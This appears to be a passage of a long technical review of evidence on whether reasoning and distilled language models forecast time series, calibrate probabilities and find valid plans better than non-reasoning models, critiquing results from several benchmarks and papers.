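The 1.5B distillation had a higher MAE on all seven datasets, but three of its reported MSEs are too low to match their MAEs. The MSE of a set of forecasts is never lower than the square of their MAE. On London electricity the distilled model's MAE was 4.231, so its MSE should be at least 17.9, yet the paper reports 1.103. The medical and Melbourne results have the same problem. Perhaps the two averages cover different forecasts, or some of the numbers are misprints. The distilled model was still clearly less accurate on the other four datasets, where its MAE was 13–61% higher.

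The size of the Melbourne error is also odd. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the training data, so an MAE of 11.573 means that the forecasts missed by more than 11 standard deviations on average. A few answers on completely the wrong scale could produce an error that large, while poor judgement about solar power is very unlikely to.

The 7B distilled model trailed Qwen2.5-7B by much less. Its MAE was higher on five of the seven datasets, usually by 5–11%. It had a much lower MAE on Paris traffic, but Qwen2.5-7B did poorly there, with an MAE of 0.899 compared with 0.633 for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across all seven datasets, the two 7B models had the same geometric mean MAE, but the distilled model's geometric mean MSE was 24% higher, which suggests that it made more large errors without being less accurate in general.

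### The distilled models had a different starting point

Zhang and colleagues describe the distilled models as R1's reasoning training combined with the architecture of Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-7B. That description omits the models' starting point, which according to *DeepSeek-R1* was Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. The models that the distilled models were compared with were general-purpose and had different instruction tuning. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of imitating R1, because the mathematical specialisation or the instruction tuning could also have made the forecasts worse.

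DeepSeek's other distillations would have allowed a better test. The 70B model started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so comparing the two would isolate the effect of distillation. The 14B and 32B models started from the general Qwen2.5 base models. Zhang and colleagues had already run Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on all of these datasets, so they would have needed to run only the 32B distillation for a fairer comparison.

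The paper also doesn't state how the researchers handled answers that were cut off or that their program couldn't read. The program looked for each forecast between two markers in the answer. If the researchers dropped the answers where this failed, the distilled models' scores leave out those failures and overstate their accuracy. If they filled in a default value, part of the measured loss in accuracy comes from failing to finish or follow the format.

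### Do the distilled models ignore the text?

The paper includes one full response from the 7B distillation. The task is to predict the next six values of a series of eight that starts at 264,778 and ends at 288,566. The first method in the response is to repeat the latest increase, which would make the sixth forecast 338,222. The model instead uses a straight line through the last three values, which makes it 308,930. The arithmetic for the line is correct, but the model never checks either method against the earlier values.

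Zhang and colleagues conclude that the distilled models rely on simplistic methods and fail to connect the text with the numbers. The printed response can't be evidence of a failure to connect the two, because its prompt contained no text. Simple methods also aren't necessarily worse. DLinear, a simple linear model trained on the series, had an average MSE of 0.529 across the study's 14 datasets, lower than the 0.749 of the best prompted language model in the main comparison.

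Other results in the paper allow a rough check on whether the distilled model loses accuracy because it ignores the text. Removing the text raised Qwen2.5-7B's MAE by 2–4% on the weather, environment, medical and London datasets. Keeping the text but replacing Qwen2.5-7B with the distilled model raised it by 5–11% on the same four. If the text helps both models about equally, ignoring it completely would explain only part of the loss. The study didn't run the distilled models without text, which would have tested this directly.

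Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that R1's reasoning was reinforced mainly through text, with little exposure to number series. This doesn't quite fit the small models, which only imitated R1's outputs. The Qwen models also learned mainly from text, so a lack of number series can't by itself explain why they did better.

DeepSeek's narrow fine-tuning data, mostly mathematics and code, is a more likely cause. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts for "Find the Time 1000 Days Later"?* (2025), the 7B distillation solved 94% of simple arithmetic word problems. It scored 47% on SQuAD, where each answer is in a short passage, and 7% on a test of finding one fact in a long text. A model like this could easily calculate a trend correctly but miss a statement that the trend will end. However, there are no Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores for comparison, so these results don't show that distillation caused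 the weakness.

One possible remedy is to distil explanations of number series instead of mathematics. In *Emergent Temporal Reasoning*, Pawlus, Helluy and Vyetrenko have a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model describe pairs of plotted series, then train 2-billion-parameter models on the descriptions. The larger model receives the correct answer first and writes a justification for it. The small models therefore train on relevant material, but the explanations rely on knowing the answer, which a forecaster never does. Developers can also train small models directly on forecasts.

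### Planning and the distillation bottleneck

One comparison on planning avoids the problem of different starting points. In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of four instruct models on two kinds of reasoning data. One was Sky-T1, a dataset of chains of thought from the reasoning model QwQ, and the other was a dataset they built using tree search. The table shows the share of Blocksworld problems each model solved.

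| Model | Original | With Sky-T1 | With tree-search data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.6% | 0.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.0% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.2% | 0.0% | 5.6% |

Fine-tuning the two larger models to imitate QwQ almost eliminated their planning ability. Every planning score is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 problems, so Qwen2.5-7B probably went from solving 53 problems to solving 2. Its score for following instructions in English also fell, from 72.8% to 24.5%. Testing only on MATH-500 would have missed these losses, because the model's score there fell only from 62.0% to 61.6%.

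Yin and colleagues call this the distillation bottleneck. In a large reasoning model, a "wait" often comes before a real correction. A small model learns to produce the word without learning when a correction is needed, and may go on reconsidering until it reaches its output limit. In one of the paper's examples, a distilled model has to translate a one-line Chinese greeting. It produces a reasonable translation, questions it, produces another and never gives a final answer.

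### Building chains of thought by tree search

The remedy is to have ordinary instruct models write chains that a small model can use. Each step in a chain has a set role, such as splitting the task into parts, proposing a hypothesis, checking the requirements or giving the answer. Most roles have a fixed opening phrase, which a language model continues. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes the ordinary thinking steps. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes the reflections, because a model that reviews its own work may repeat the same mistake.

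The possible continuations form a tree, which the researchers explore by Monte Carlo tree search. To choose the next step $i$ to expand, the search calculates a score for each candidate:

$$\text{UCB}_i = \frac{v_i}{N_i} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_i}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the reward collected through the step, $N_i$ is the number of visits to it, and $C$ sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited steps. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the search has visited the parent 20 times. A step with 9 successes in 15 visits scores 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, and a step with 2 successes in 5 visits scores 0.40 + 0.77 = 1.17. The search expands the second step despite its lower success rate, because five visits are too few to rule it out.

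When a branch reaches an answer, a program checks it against fixed rules and passes the reward back up the tree. After a wrong answer, the search can return to an earlier step and have the other model reflect on it. Yin and colleagues then use paths that ended in a correct answer as training data. A problem usually has several such paths, so they can choose long or short ones.

The gains from this data are modest. Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 10.0% to 12.4% would be 12 problems out of 500 and could be chance. The two smallest models improved more clearly but still failed about 19 problems in 20. It is also unclear which change helped, because the new data differs from Sky-T1 in its authors and structure as well as its chain length.

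### Missing answers or bad plans?

Yin and colleagues also applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to the Llama model that had learned from tree-search data. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Accuracy on Blocksworld fell from 12.4% to 2.0%, mainly because the share of problems on which the model did not reach an answer rose from 1.8% to 93.6%. When the model did answer, its plan was valid almost a third of the time, though these were probably the easier problems.

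The researchers then added four corrections one after another. They used the shortest correct chains as the better answers, allowed for mislabelled pairs, mixed in ordinary fine-tuning, and excluded the opening text that both answers in a pair share. Together these brought accuracy back to 12.6% and cut missing answers to 10.2%. That accuracy is almost the same as before DPO, so for planning the corrections mostly repaired the damage from DPO.

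Shorter chains don't reduce missing answers on every task either. In a separate comparison of long, medium and short chains for DPO, short chains reduced missing answers in English instruction following from 22% to 4%, but the share on Blocksworld stayed at about 6% at all three lengths.

Yin and colleagues report missing answers only for models trained on their own data. Reasoning chains that never end probably also explain much of the collapse in accuracy after training on Sky-T1, but the paper doesn't measure this.

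The Sky-T1 result may not apply to DeepSeek's distillations. Sky-T1 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME problems from 15.0% to 9.4%, whereas the 7B distillation of R1 scores 55.5% on AIME. The distillation's higher score evidently comes from DeepSeek's data and a starting model specialized for mathematics. These scores don't show whether the distilled model can also plan, and *Marco-o1 v2* didn't test it on Blocksworld.

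### Does size decide the matter?

Yin and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to the limited capacity of small models, noting that Sky-T1 works well on models with 32 billion parameters. But they fine-tuned no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so their planning results don't show at what size the problem ends.

Date arithmetic gives some indirect evidence. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts for "Find the Time 1000 Days Later"?*, accuracy on the first version of the task was 32% for the 1.5B distillation of R1, 34% for the 7B, 89% for the 14B and 99% for the 32B. Either size or the starting model could explain the jump between 7B and 14B, because DeepSeek built the two smaller models from Qwen2.5-Math and the two larger ones from the general Qwen2.5. On a second version of the task, the 7B model scored higher than the 14B, 68% to 55%. On three more versions, none of the four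 models exceeded 5%.

Results on simple word problems also suggest that model size affects accuracy, even without distillation. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. Smaller models almost always failed, while large ones such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B sometimes succeeded. A small model may therefore lack abilities it needs to use the reasoning it learns from a larger one. But neither size nor reasoning training made the answers reliable. GPT-4's success rate went from nearly 0 to nearly 100% when only the numbers changed, and the success rates of the full-size R1 and o1-mini also fluctuated strongly across versions of the problem.

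A large distilled model can still forecast much worse than its teacher. When Wang and colleagues tested five reasoning models with their TimeReasoner method, R1 did best in both evaluations and its 70B distillation did worst. The study didn't include Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model that was trained to make the 70B distillation, so we can't tell whether distillation made it a worse forecaster. Even a distillation that matched R1 might not beat non-reasoning models, since R1 did worse than V3 on TimesX.

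## Does reasoning give better probabilities for future events?

More reasoning often helps a model pick the right answer, but it can also make the model far too confident in its answers. Most of the evidence for this overconfidence comes from questions that aren't about future events. In the best controlled test on real forecasts, turning reasoning on made little difference at long range and helped one model at medium range.

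The events include election results, court rulings and price moves. Levy calls predicting them judgmental forecasting, to distinguish it from extending a series of numbers.

### Being right and being sure

A probability forecast can be good in two ways. It can favour the outcome that happens, and it can state the right degree of confidence. Suppose a model answers ten yes/no questions without thinking, and gets six right while stating 70% confidence each time. With thinking, it gets seven right but states 95% confidence each time.

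| | Right answers | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 6 of 10 | 70% | 0.25 |
| With thinking | 7 of 10 | 95% | 0.27 |
| With thinking, but less sure | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.21 |

Thinking made the model more accurate but worsened its Brier score, which a study reporting only accuracy would not show. A mistake at 95% confidence adds a penalty of 0.90 and a mistake at 70% adds 0.49, so three mistakes at 95% add more than four at 70%. In the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, $p$ is now the stated confidence and $q$ the share of right answers. Thinking reduces the second term from 0.24 to 0.21 but raises the first from 0.01 to 0.06.

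### The most accurate models on System1-Arena

Chen and colleagues compared 30 models on System1-Arena, a benchmark of decisions with a fixed set of options. Forecasting was the worst of 13 subject areas for 25 of the 29 models that answered the benchmark's general questions. The 1,420 forecasting questions include yes/no events, events with several possible outcomes on the prediction market Polymarket, and questions such as which of three energy prices will rise most over 90 days. Many questions have more than two options, so 50% accuracy can be much better than guessing.

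The table shows forecasting accuracy for some of the models. The token counts are averages per request over all the general questions and include the answer.

| Model | Reasoning | Tokens written | Forecasting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | lowest effort | 132 | 61.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | lowest effort | 55 | 57.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | off | 37 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | lowest effort | 765 | 52.1% |
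| GPT-6 Luna | off | 40 | 49.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | off | 0 | 42.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | lowest effort | 95 | 40.9% |

The two best forecasters both reason, but this is weak evidence that reasoning made them good. Grok 4.7 wrote far more than any other model and still did slightly worse than GPT-6 Sol, which had reasoning turned off. GPT-6 Astra wrote only 18 more tokens per request than Sol, too few for much reasoning, so its lead over Sol probably comes mostly from other differences between the two models.

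The models also differ in size and training data. Some of the yes/no questions come from a set published in 2024, so a recent model's training data may include the outcomes. Chen and colleagues warn that some of their material may have appeared in training data.

### One model at several reasoning budgets

A better test keeps the model fixed. Chen and colleagues had four open models write one chain of thought per question, up to 2,048 tokens. They cut each chain at several lengths and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer label at that point.

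Accuracy rose for all four models at the larger thinking budgets. Qwen3.8-27B went from 70.2% with thinking off to 75.6% with a 2,048-token budget, but its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430 (on a scale of 0 to 2). Its average confidence in the answer it chose rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, so its overconfidence grew from 11 to 22 percentage points.

Very short reasoning budgets could lower accuracy. DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 56.3% when its chain of thought ended after 128 tokens, perhaps because this cut it off in the middle of an argument.

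Only three of the 87 tasks in these results involve forecasting. Each task has equal weight, so a ten-point change in accuracy on all three would move the overall figure by about 0.3 points. Thinking could therefore have made the forecasts much better or much worse without visibly changing the overall figure.

Chen and colleagues' measure of confidence probably also exaggerates the overconfidence. Once a chain of thought concludes that the answer is B, the next token is almost certain to be "B", even if another chain from the same model would have concluded A. Suppose seven out of ten chains conclude A and three conclude B. Averaging over many chains would give A a probability of about 70%, but a single chain gives nearly 100% to whichever answer it reached. Sampling several chains, as in self-consistency, might therefore remove much of the overconfidence.

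Commercial models in the same study wrote their probabilities as numbers instead. The three that reasoned, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, had the three best overall Brier scores of all the models (0.232, 0.282 and 0.306). They may just be better models, but their scores show that reasoning doesn't necessarily ruin a model's probabilities.

### Overconfidence on questions with known answers

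Models that state their confidence can still be too sure of their answers. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), Mei, Zhang and colleagues tested four early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on five sets of questions about science, general knowledge and other subjects. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They became more overconfident when the researchers raised the reasoning effort, especially on questions they got wrong.

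Reasoning training may contribute to this, because rewarding a model for correct final answers gives it no credit for honestly expressing doubt. Training that scores the model's stated probabilities could change that.

Mei and colleagues also tried a second pass, in which a model looked for flaws in the first chain of thought and then stated a new confidence. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

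A model's thinking budget can also affect how it judges other people's confidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) used 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, whose authors had labelled each statement as low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid the labels and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them, with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

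Accuracy was 41.7% without thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 64–192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. The initial gain was ten statements and could be chance, but the drop from the peak was 28 statements and is less likely to be.

The model's average guess was 6% too high without thinking and 21% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, guessing how strong the evidence is that various substances cause cancer, the excess rose from 16% without thinking to 36% with 320 tokens. Both budgets are fairly small, so these results don't show that confidence keeps rising with longer thinking.

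Here "overconfident" means that Gemini overestimated how sure the scientists were. A model could make this mistake and still give sensible probabilities for its own forecasts. The study is evidence that more thinking can distort judgements about uncertainty, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be for future events.

### KalshiBench and a misread prompt

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, used real forecasts and reached a stronger conclusion, that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The paper's benchmark, KalshiBench, takes questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. Five models answered 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

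GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort had a Brier score of 0.433, the worst of the five models. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, was 39.5 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. Only Claude did better than always predicting 40%, the share of questions that resolved "yes".

However, Nel's tables suggest that most of the models misunderstood the prompt, which calls for a yes or no answer followed by the model's confidence *that the answer is "yes"*. A model that answers "no" should therefore give a number below 50. The table compares how often each model answered "no" with how often it gave a number below 50.

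| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Answered "no" | Probability below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 65.7% | 0.346 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 65.3% | 0.433 | 231 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one probability below 50%. It evidently reported its confidence in its own answer, so if it wrote "no" and "95", the scoring counted that as a 95% chance of "yes". Claude, the only model that mostly followed the instruction to give the probability of "yes", also had by far the best score.

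Nel's other figures allow a rough correction. If GPT-5.2's numbers are its confidence in its own answers, its Brier score is about 0.25, close to the 0.24 of the forecaster who always says 40%. It was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65%, compared with 74% and 69% for Claude. With this correction, a gap between the models remains, but it is much smaller than the published one.

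The study doesn't show that reasoning causes that remaining gap. Nel didn't run GPT-5.2 at a lower reasoning effort, and prompted all five models to write out their reasoning before answering. Nel suggests that a model may use a long chain of thought to add arguments for its first guess, and so become more confident without new evidence. That is plausible, but testing it would require running the same model at several effort levels with a clearer prompt.

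### Forecasts in a simulated world

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) rules out leaked answers by asking models to forecast simulated events. The researchers had computer players compete in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game about building civilisations. They stopped each game at turn 60 and gave the models a report of about 300 lines on its history and current state. A typical question asked whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities by turn 240. The researchers then let the game continue and scored the answers.

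Among the nine highlighted models that completed every part of the benchmark, GPT-5.1 had the best Brier score on yes/no questions (0.220) and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst (0.313). *Is Capability a Liability?*, a related paper by the same team (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), lists which models reasoned during the test. GPT-5.1 ran with reasoning off, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with it on. On questions with numerical answers, the best model (o3) and the worst (Gemini 2.5 Pro) both reasoned.

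Whether a model used reasoning was a poor predictor of its rank. Misreading the report doesn't explain the forecasting errors, since all nine models made almost no mistakes on questions about the current turn. The questions come from only 11 games, and one unexpected war can settle many answers at once, so small differences in rank mean little.

Lee and colleagues also tested two Grok models in both reasoning and non-reasoning versions. Comparing the two versions of each model would measure the effect of reasoning better than the overall ranking does, but the researchers only ranked the versions separately.

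### Turning thinking on for the same forecasts

Merrill and colleagues mainly studied quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly fall, such as cases in an epidemic. In long-range forecasts, models with higher general ability gave worse probability distributions, as measured by CRPS, because they put the upper end of the distribution far too high.

This error can have no effect on the Brier score. Suppose two models both give a 20% chance of more than 500 measles cases. One predicts about 600 cases if that happens, and the other predicts 50,000. They get the same Brier score on whether there will be more than 500 cases, but if 300 cases occur, the second model has a much worse CRPS. In the simulated games, more capable models had better Brier scores but worse long-range CRPS.

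Merrill and colleagues report that the link between ability and bad long-range forecasts was stronger among the 11 models that reasoned (a correlation of −0.56) than among all 28 models (−0.42), which they take as a sign that the pattern intensifies when models reason. But the link was stronger still (−0.79) among the six models that had reasoning switched off. Both groups are small, and neither correlation measures how a model's forecasts change when it starts to reason.

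A rerun with three of the models does show that. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had all forecast measles cases in US states without thinking, and the researchers repeated 300 of the series with thinking on. The Claude models had a budget of 8,000 tokens, and GPT-5.1 ran at high effort. The table shows the change in CRPS, and a negative value means thinking helped.

| Model | 16 weeks ahead | 20 weeks ahead |
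|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3.7 | −2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.1 | −5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | −22.4 | +5.2 |

The scores at 16 weeks were between 520 and 628, so most of these changes are about 1% or less. The largest, GPT-5.1's improvement, is about 4%. At 8 and 12 weeks, thinking lowered GPT-5.1's CRPS by about 44 points, an improvement of roughly 8–16%.

This is the most useful comparison here for judging reasoning itself, because the models and the series stayed the same. It doesn't support the idea that thinking generally makes probability forecasts worse. But it covers only one disease and three models, and the models forecast a range of case numbers. Forecasting an election or a court case might require a different kind of judgement, and longer reasoning may also give a model more chances to pick up misleading details.

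### Does search matter more?

A common reply is that forecasters need recent information more than longer reasoning. If an election depends on a scandal that broke last week, a model with an older knowledge cutoff can't deduce that the scandal happened.

Lacombe and colleagues base this argument on a test in which web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in guessing the hidden confidence labels on IPCC statements from 48.7% to 89.3%. But the IPCC prints each label right after its statement, so the model may have found the answers online, which it couldn't do for events that haven't happened yet.

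Live competitions give better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which collects probabilities for events before anyone knows the outcome. Epoch AI notes that models therefore can't have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and others are about future values in public databases.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) by July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters out old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model combines them.

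The claim of parity has weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, and the institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. The human score also depends partly on luck, since half of it rests on just 57 market questions, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data.

Even if parity is real, we can't tell from it how much is due to search and how much to reasoning. Teams on the main leaderboard can combine search, extra training and several models, and Cassi's system uses language models at nearly every stage. Good search also takes judgement about what to look for and which reports to trust.

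Results from the forecasting site Metaculus suggest that forecasting performance depends on both the model and the system built around it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that specialised forecasting systems improve forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, during the first year of Metaculus's bot tournaments, the biggest difference between bots was whether they used a leading model. Some simple bots that made a single forecast reached the top five.

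ForecastBench-Sim shows that access to information doesn't fully explain how well models forecast. All the models read the same report and had no web search, yet their Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so some models used the report well and others did worse than if they had ignored it.

A direct test would run one model with thinking on and off, both with and without the same set of news articles. If thinking improved the forecasts only when the model had the articles, it would mainly be helping the model weigh evidence. If the articles helped equally in both modes and thinking added nothing, those who think search matters more than reasoning would be right.

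## Do reasoning models find valid plans more often?

Reasoning models find valid plans more often than non-reasoning models, usually by a wide margin. The advantage is clearest on problems whose wording gives no hint of the solution, and it mostly holds when researchers compare the same model with thinking on and off. It can disappear when time is short and a program checks each attempt, because a model that answers directly can try more plans in the available time.

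### Early models on PlanBench

When Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench, many claims about planning by language models were based on everyday tasks, such as making breakfast. A model can often handle these tasks by recalling similar instructions from its training data. Each PlanBench prompt instead includes the rules of an artificial world.

The main Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and the shortest solutions take 2 to 16 steps. Each prompt contained one solved example. InstructGPT-3 solved 6.8% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 34.3%. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solves all 600.

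### Why disguise the names?

Even a valid Blocksworld plan may come partly from word association. The training data contain many descriptions of people picking things up and putting them down, so a model can predict that "put down" follows "unstack" without working out what either action does to the blocks.

PlanBench therefore includes a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of actions and relations with unrelated words. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack", and one object "craves" another instead of being on top of it. The prompt still states all the rules and every problem has the same solutions as before, so if a language model's score falls, the wording must be the cause. A planning program is unaffected because it never uses the meanings of the words.

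Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi tested this logic in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) by renaming a growing share of the predicates, which are terms such as "on" that describe facts. As the share rose from none to all, the proportion of Blocksworld problems for which a language model found a valid plan fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions weren't met, but it never refused to answer.

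A lower score doesn't prove that a model was only associating words, because the meaning of a word like "attack" may also mislead a model that is reasoning. Some tests use random strings to avoid this.

### The first test of o1

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested the first o1 models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on the 600 problems within about a week of the models' release. The table shows the share of problems each model solved without a worked example in the prompt.

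| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 97.8% | 52.8% |

On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-mini did slightly worse than the best non-reasoning model, but both reasoning models did far better than all the other models on the disguised version. GPT-4 solved only about 10% of the disguised problems even when the researchers told it what each disguised word meant.

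The researchers also wrote a version with random strings in place of the names, in case o1's training data had included Mystery Blocksworld. On this version, o1-preview solved 37.3% of the problems, down from 52.8%. The prompts were also in a different format, which may explain part of the drop.

Because o1-preview didn't always follow the required format, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to convert its answers to PDDL. Earlier models had to get the format right themselves, so the comparison favoured o1-preview, but this is unlikely to account for a rise from 0% to 52.8%.

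The gains didn't extend to long plans. On 110 larger problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, even with the ordinary names. It also recognised only 27 of 100 unsolvable problems as impossible, and wrote full but necessarily wrong plans for 54.

### Eight competition domains

The largest comparison of language models with planning programs is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), which they revised in 2026 to include newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some are much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

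Each model received the domain and task in PDDL, examples with solutions from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A task counted as solved if the plan passed the validator VAL. The planning programs had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three, had won the competition's track for finding any valid plan.

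The disguised versions replaced all names with random strings.

| Solver | Original names (of 360) | Disguised names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 is the only non-reasoning model in the table. GPT-3.5, which Corrêa and colleagues also tested, solved nothing.

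The models did especially well in Childsnack, where the task is to make sandwiches and serve them to children at different tables, taking account of allergies. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. Even DeepSeek-R1 solved 33, more than any of the three planners. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models excel in domains with repetitive patterns of actions. A model that has worked out how to serve one child can repeat the pattern for the others, while a planner may search through many nearly equivalent combinations of bread, trays and children.

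They did much worse in Rovers, where several vehicles explore a planet, collect samples, take pictures and send back data. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Solving a task means dividing the work among the vehicles and finding routes for them, so there is probably less of a pattern to repeat.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead of 11 tasks depends on this mix of domains. Scorpion Maidu solved more tasks in four of the eight domains, and leaving out just Childsnack would put Scorpion Maidu ahead, 211 to 201. Using the best of the three planners in each domain would solve 253 tasks, although nobody would know in advance which one to choose. The best model can fairly be called competitive with planners, but not better than them.

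### How much of the jump is due to reasoning?

GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think this difference is probably due to GPT-5's training in reasoning, but the two models are from different generations and differ in many other ways. They didn't test GPT-5 at a lower reasoning effort or any model with thinking turned off, and they had no DeepSeek-V3 results to compare with R1's.

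The prompt may also have lowered GPT-4.1's score. The models had to give only the plan, so GPT-4.1 could not work through the problem first, while the reasoning models could do so before answering. GPT-4.1 might have solved more than 20 tasks with a prompted chain of thought.

Newer pretraining can't fully explain the gap between the two kinds of model. DeepSeek released R1's base model before GPT-4.1 came out, yet R1 solved almost eight times as many tasks as GPT-4.1. But R1 and GPT-4.1 come from different companies, so estimating the effect of reasoning requires a more closely matched pair.

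### Models that recognise the disguise

Disguising names works less well if the model can still identify the domain. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought and found that it often could. For example, it identified Sokoban from the fact that objects moved on a grid and something could push them, even though every name was a random string. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

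Disguising the names lowered Gemini's score by seven tasks both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134). If Gemini had succeeded by recognising domains and using strategies it remembered from training, its score should have fallen much more in the domains it didn't recognise. Memory may still have helped with some tasks, but it can't explain most of the success on disguised problems.

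Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, found a similar case with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They gave it the same Blocksworld problems under 15 sets of disguised names. When the names were random strings, which researchers often treat as the strictest disguise, QwQ recognised Blocksworld and reasoned for only about 2,000 tokens. With other names, it usually needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens and showed no sign of recognising the domain.

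QwQ's accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld ranged from 5% to 47% across different sets of substitute names. It did worst when the words suggested another coherent activity, such as gardening or a court case, and better when the words were largely unrelated. A single score on this test therefore depends heavily on which words the researchers chose.

### Pairs with the same base model

Kharlapenko and colleagues also compare models that are much more closely matched than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, as do two of DeepSeek's distillations and the instruct models paired with them in the table below. All the models attempted the same 300 four-block problems, and the instruct models were prompted to write a chain of thought.

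| Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 38% → 96% | 0% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 38% → 81% | 0% → 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 40% → 66% | 2% → 10% |

These are large gains. The Llama result is particularly informative because DeepSeek made the distilled model by training that same instruct model on R1's output, which clearly improved its planning. In *Marco-o1 v2*, however, fine-tuning 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on a reasoning model's output almost eliminated their planning ability, so size or better training data evidently matters a great deal.

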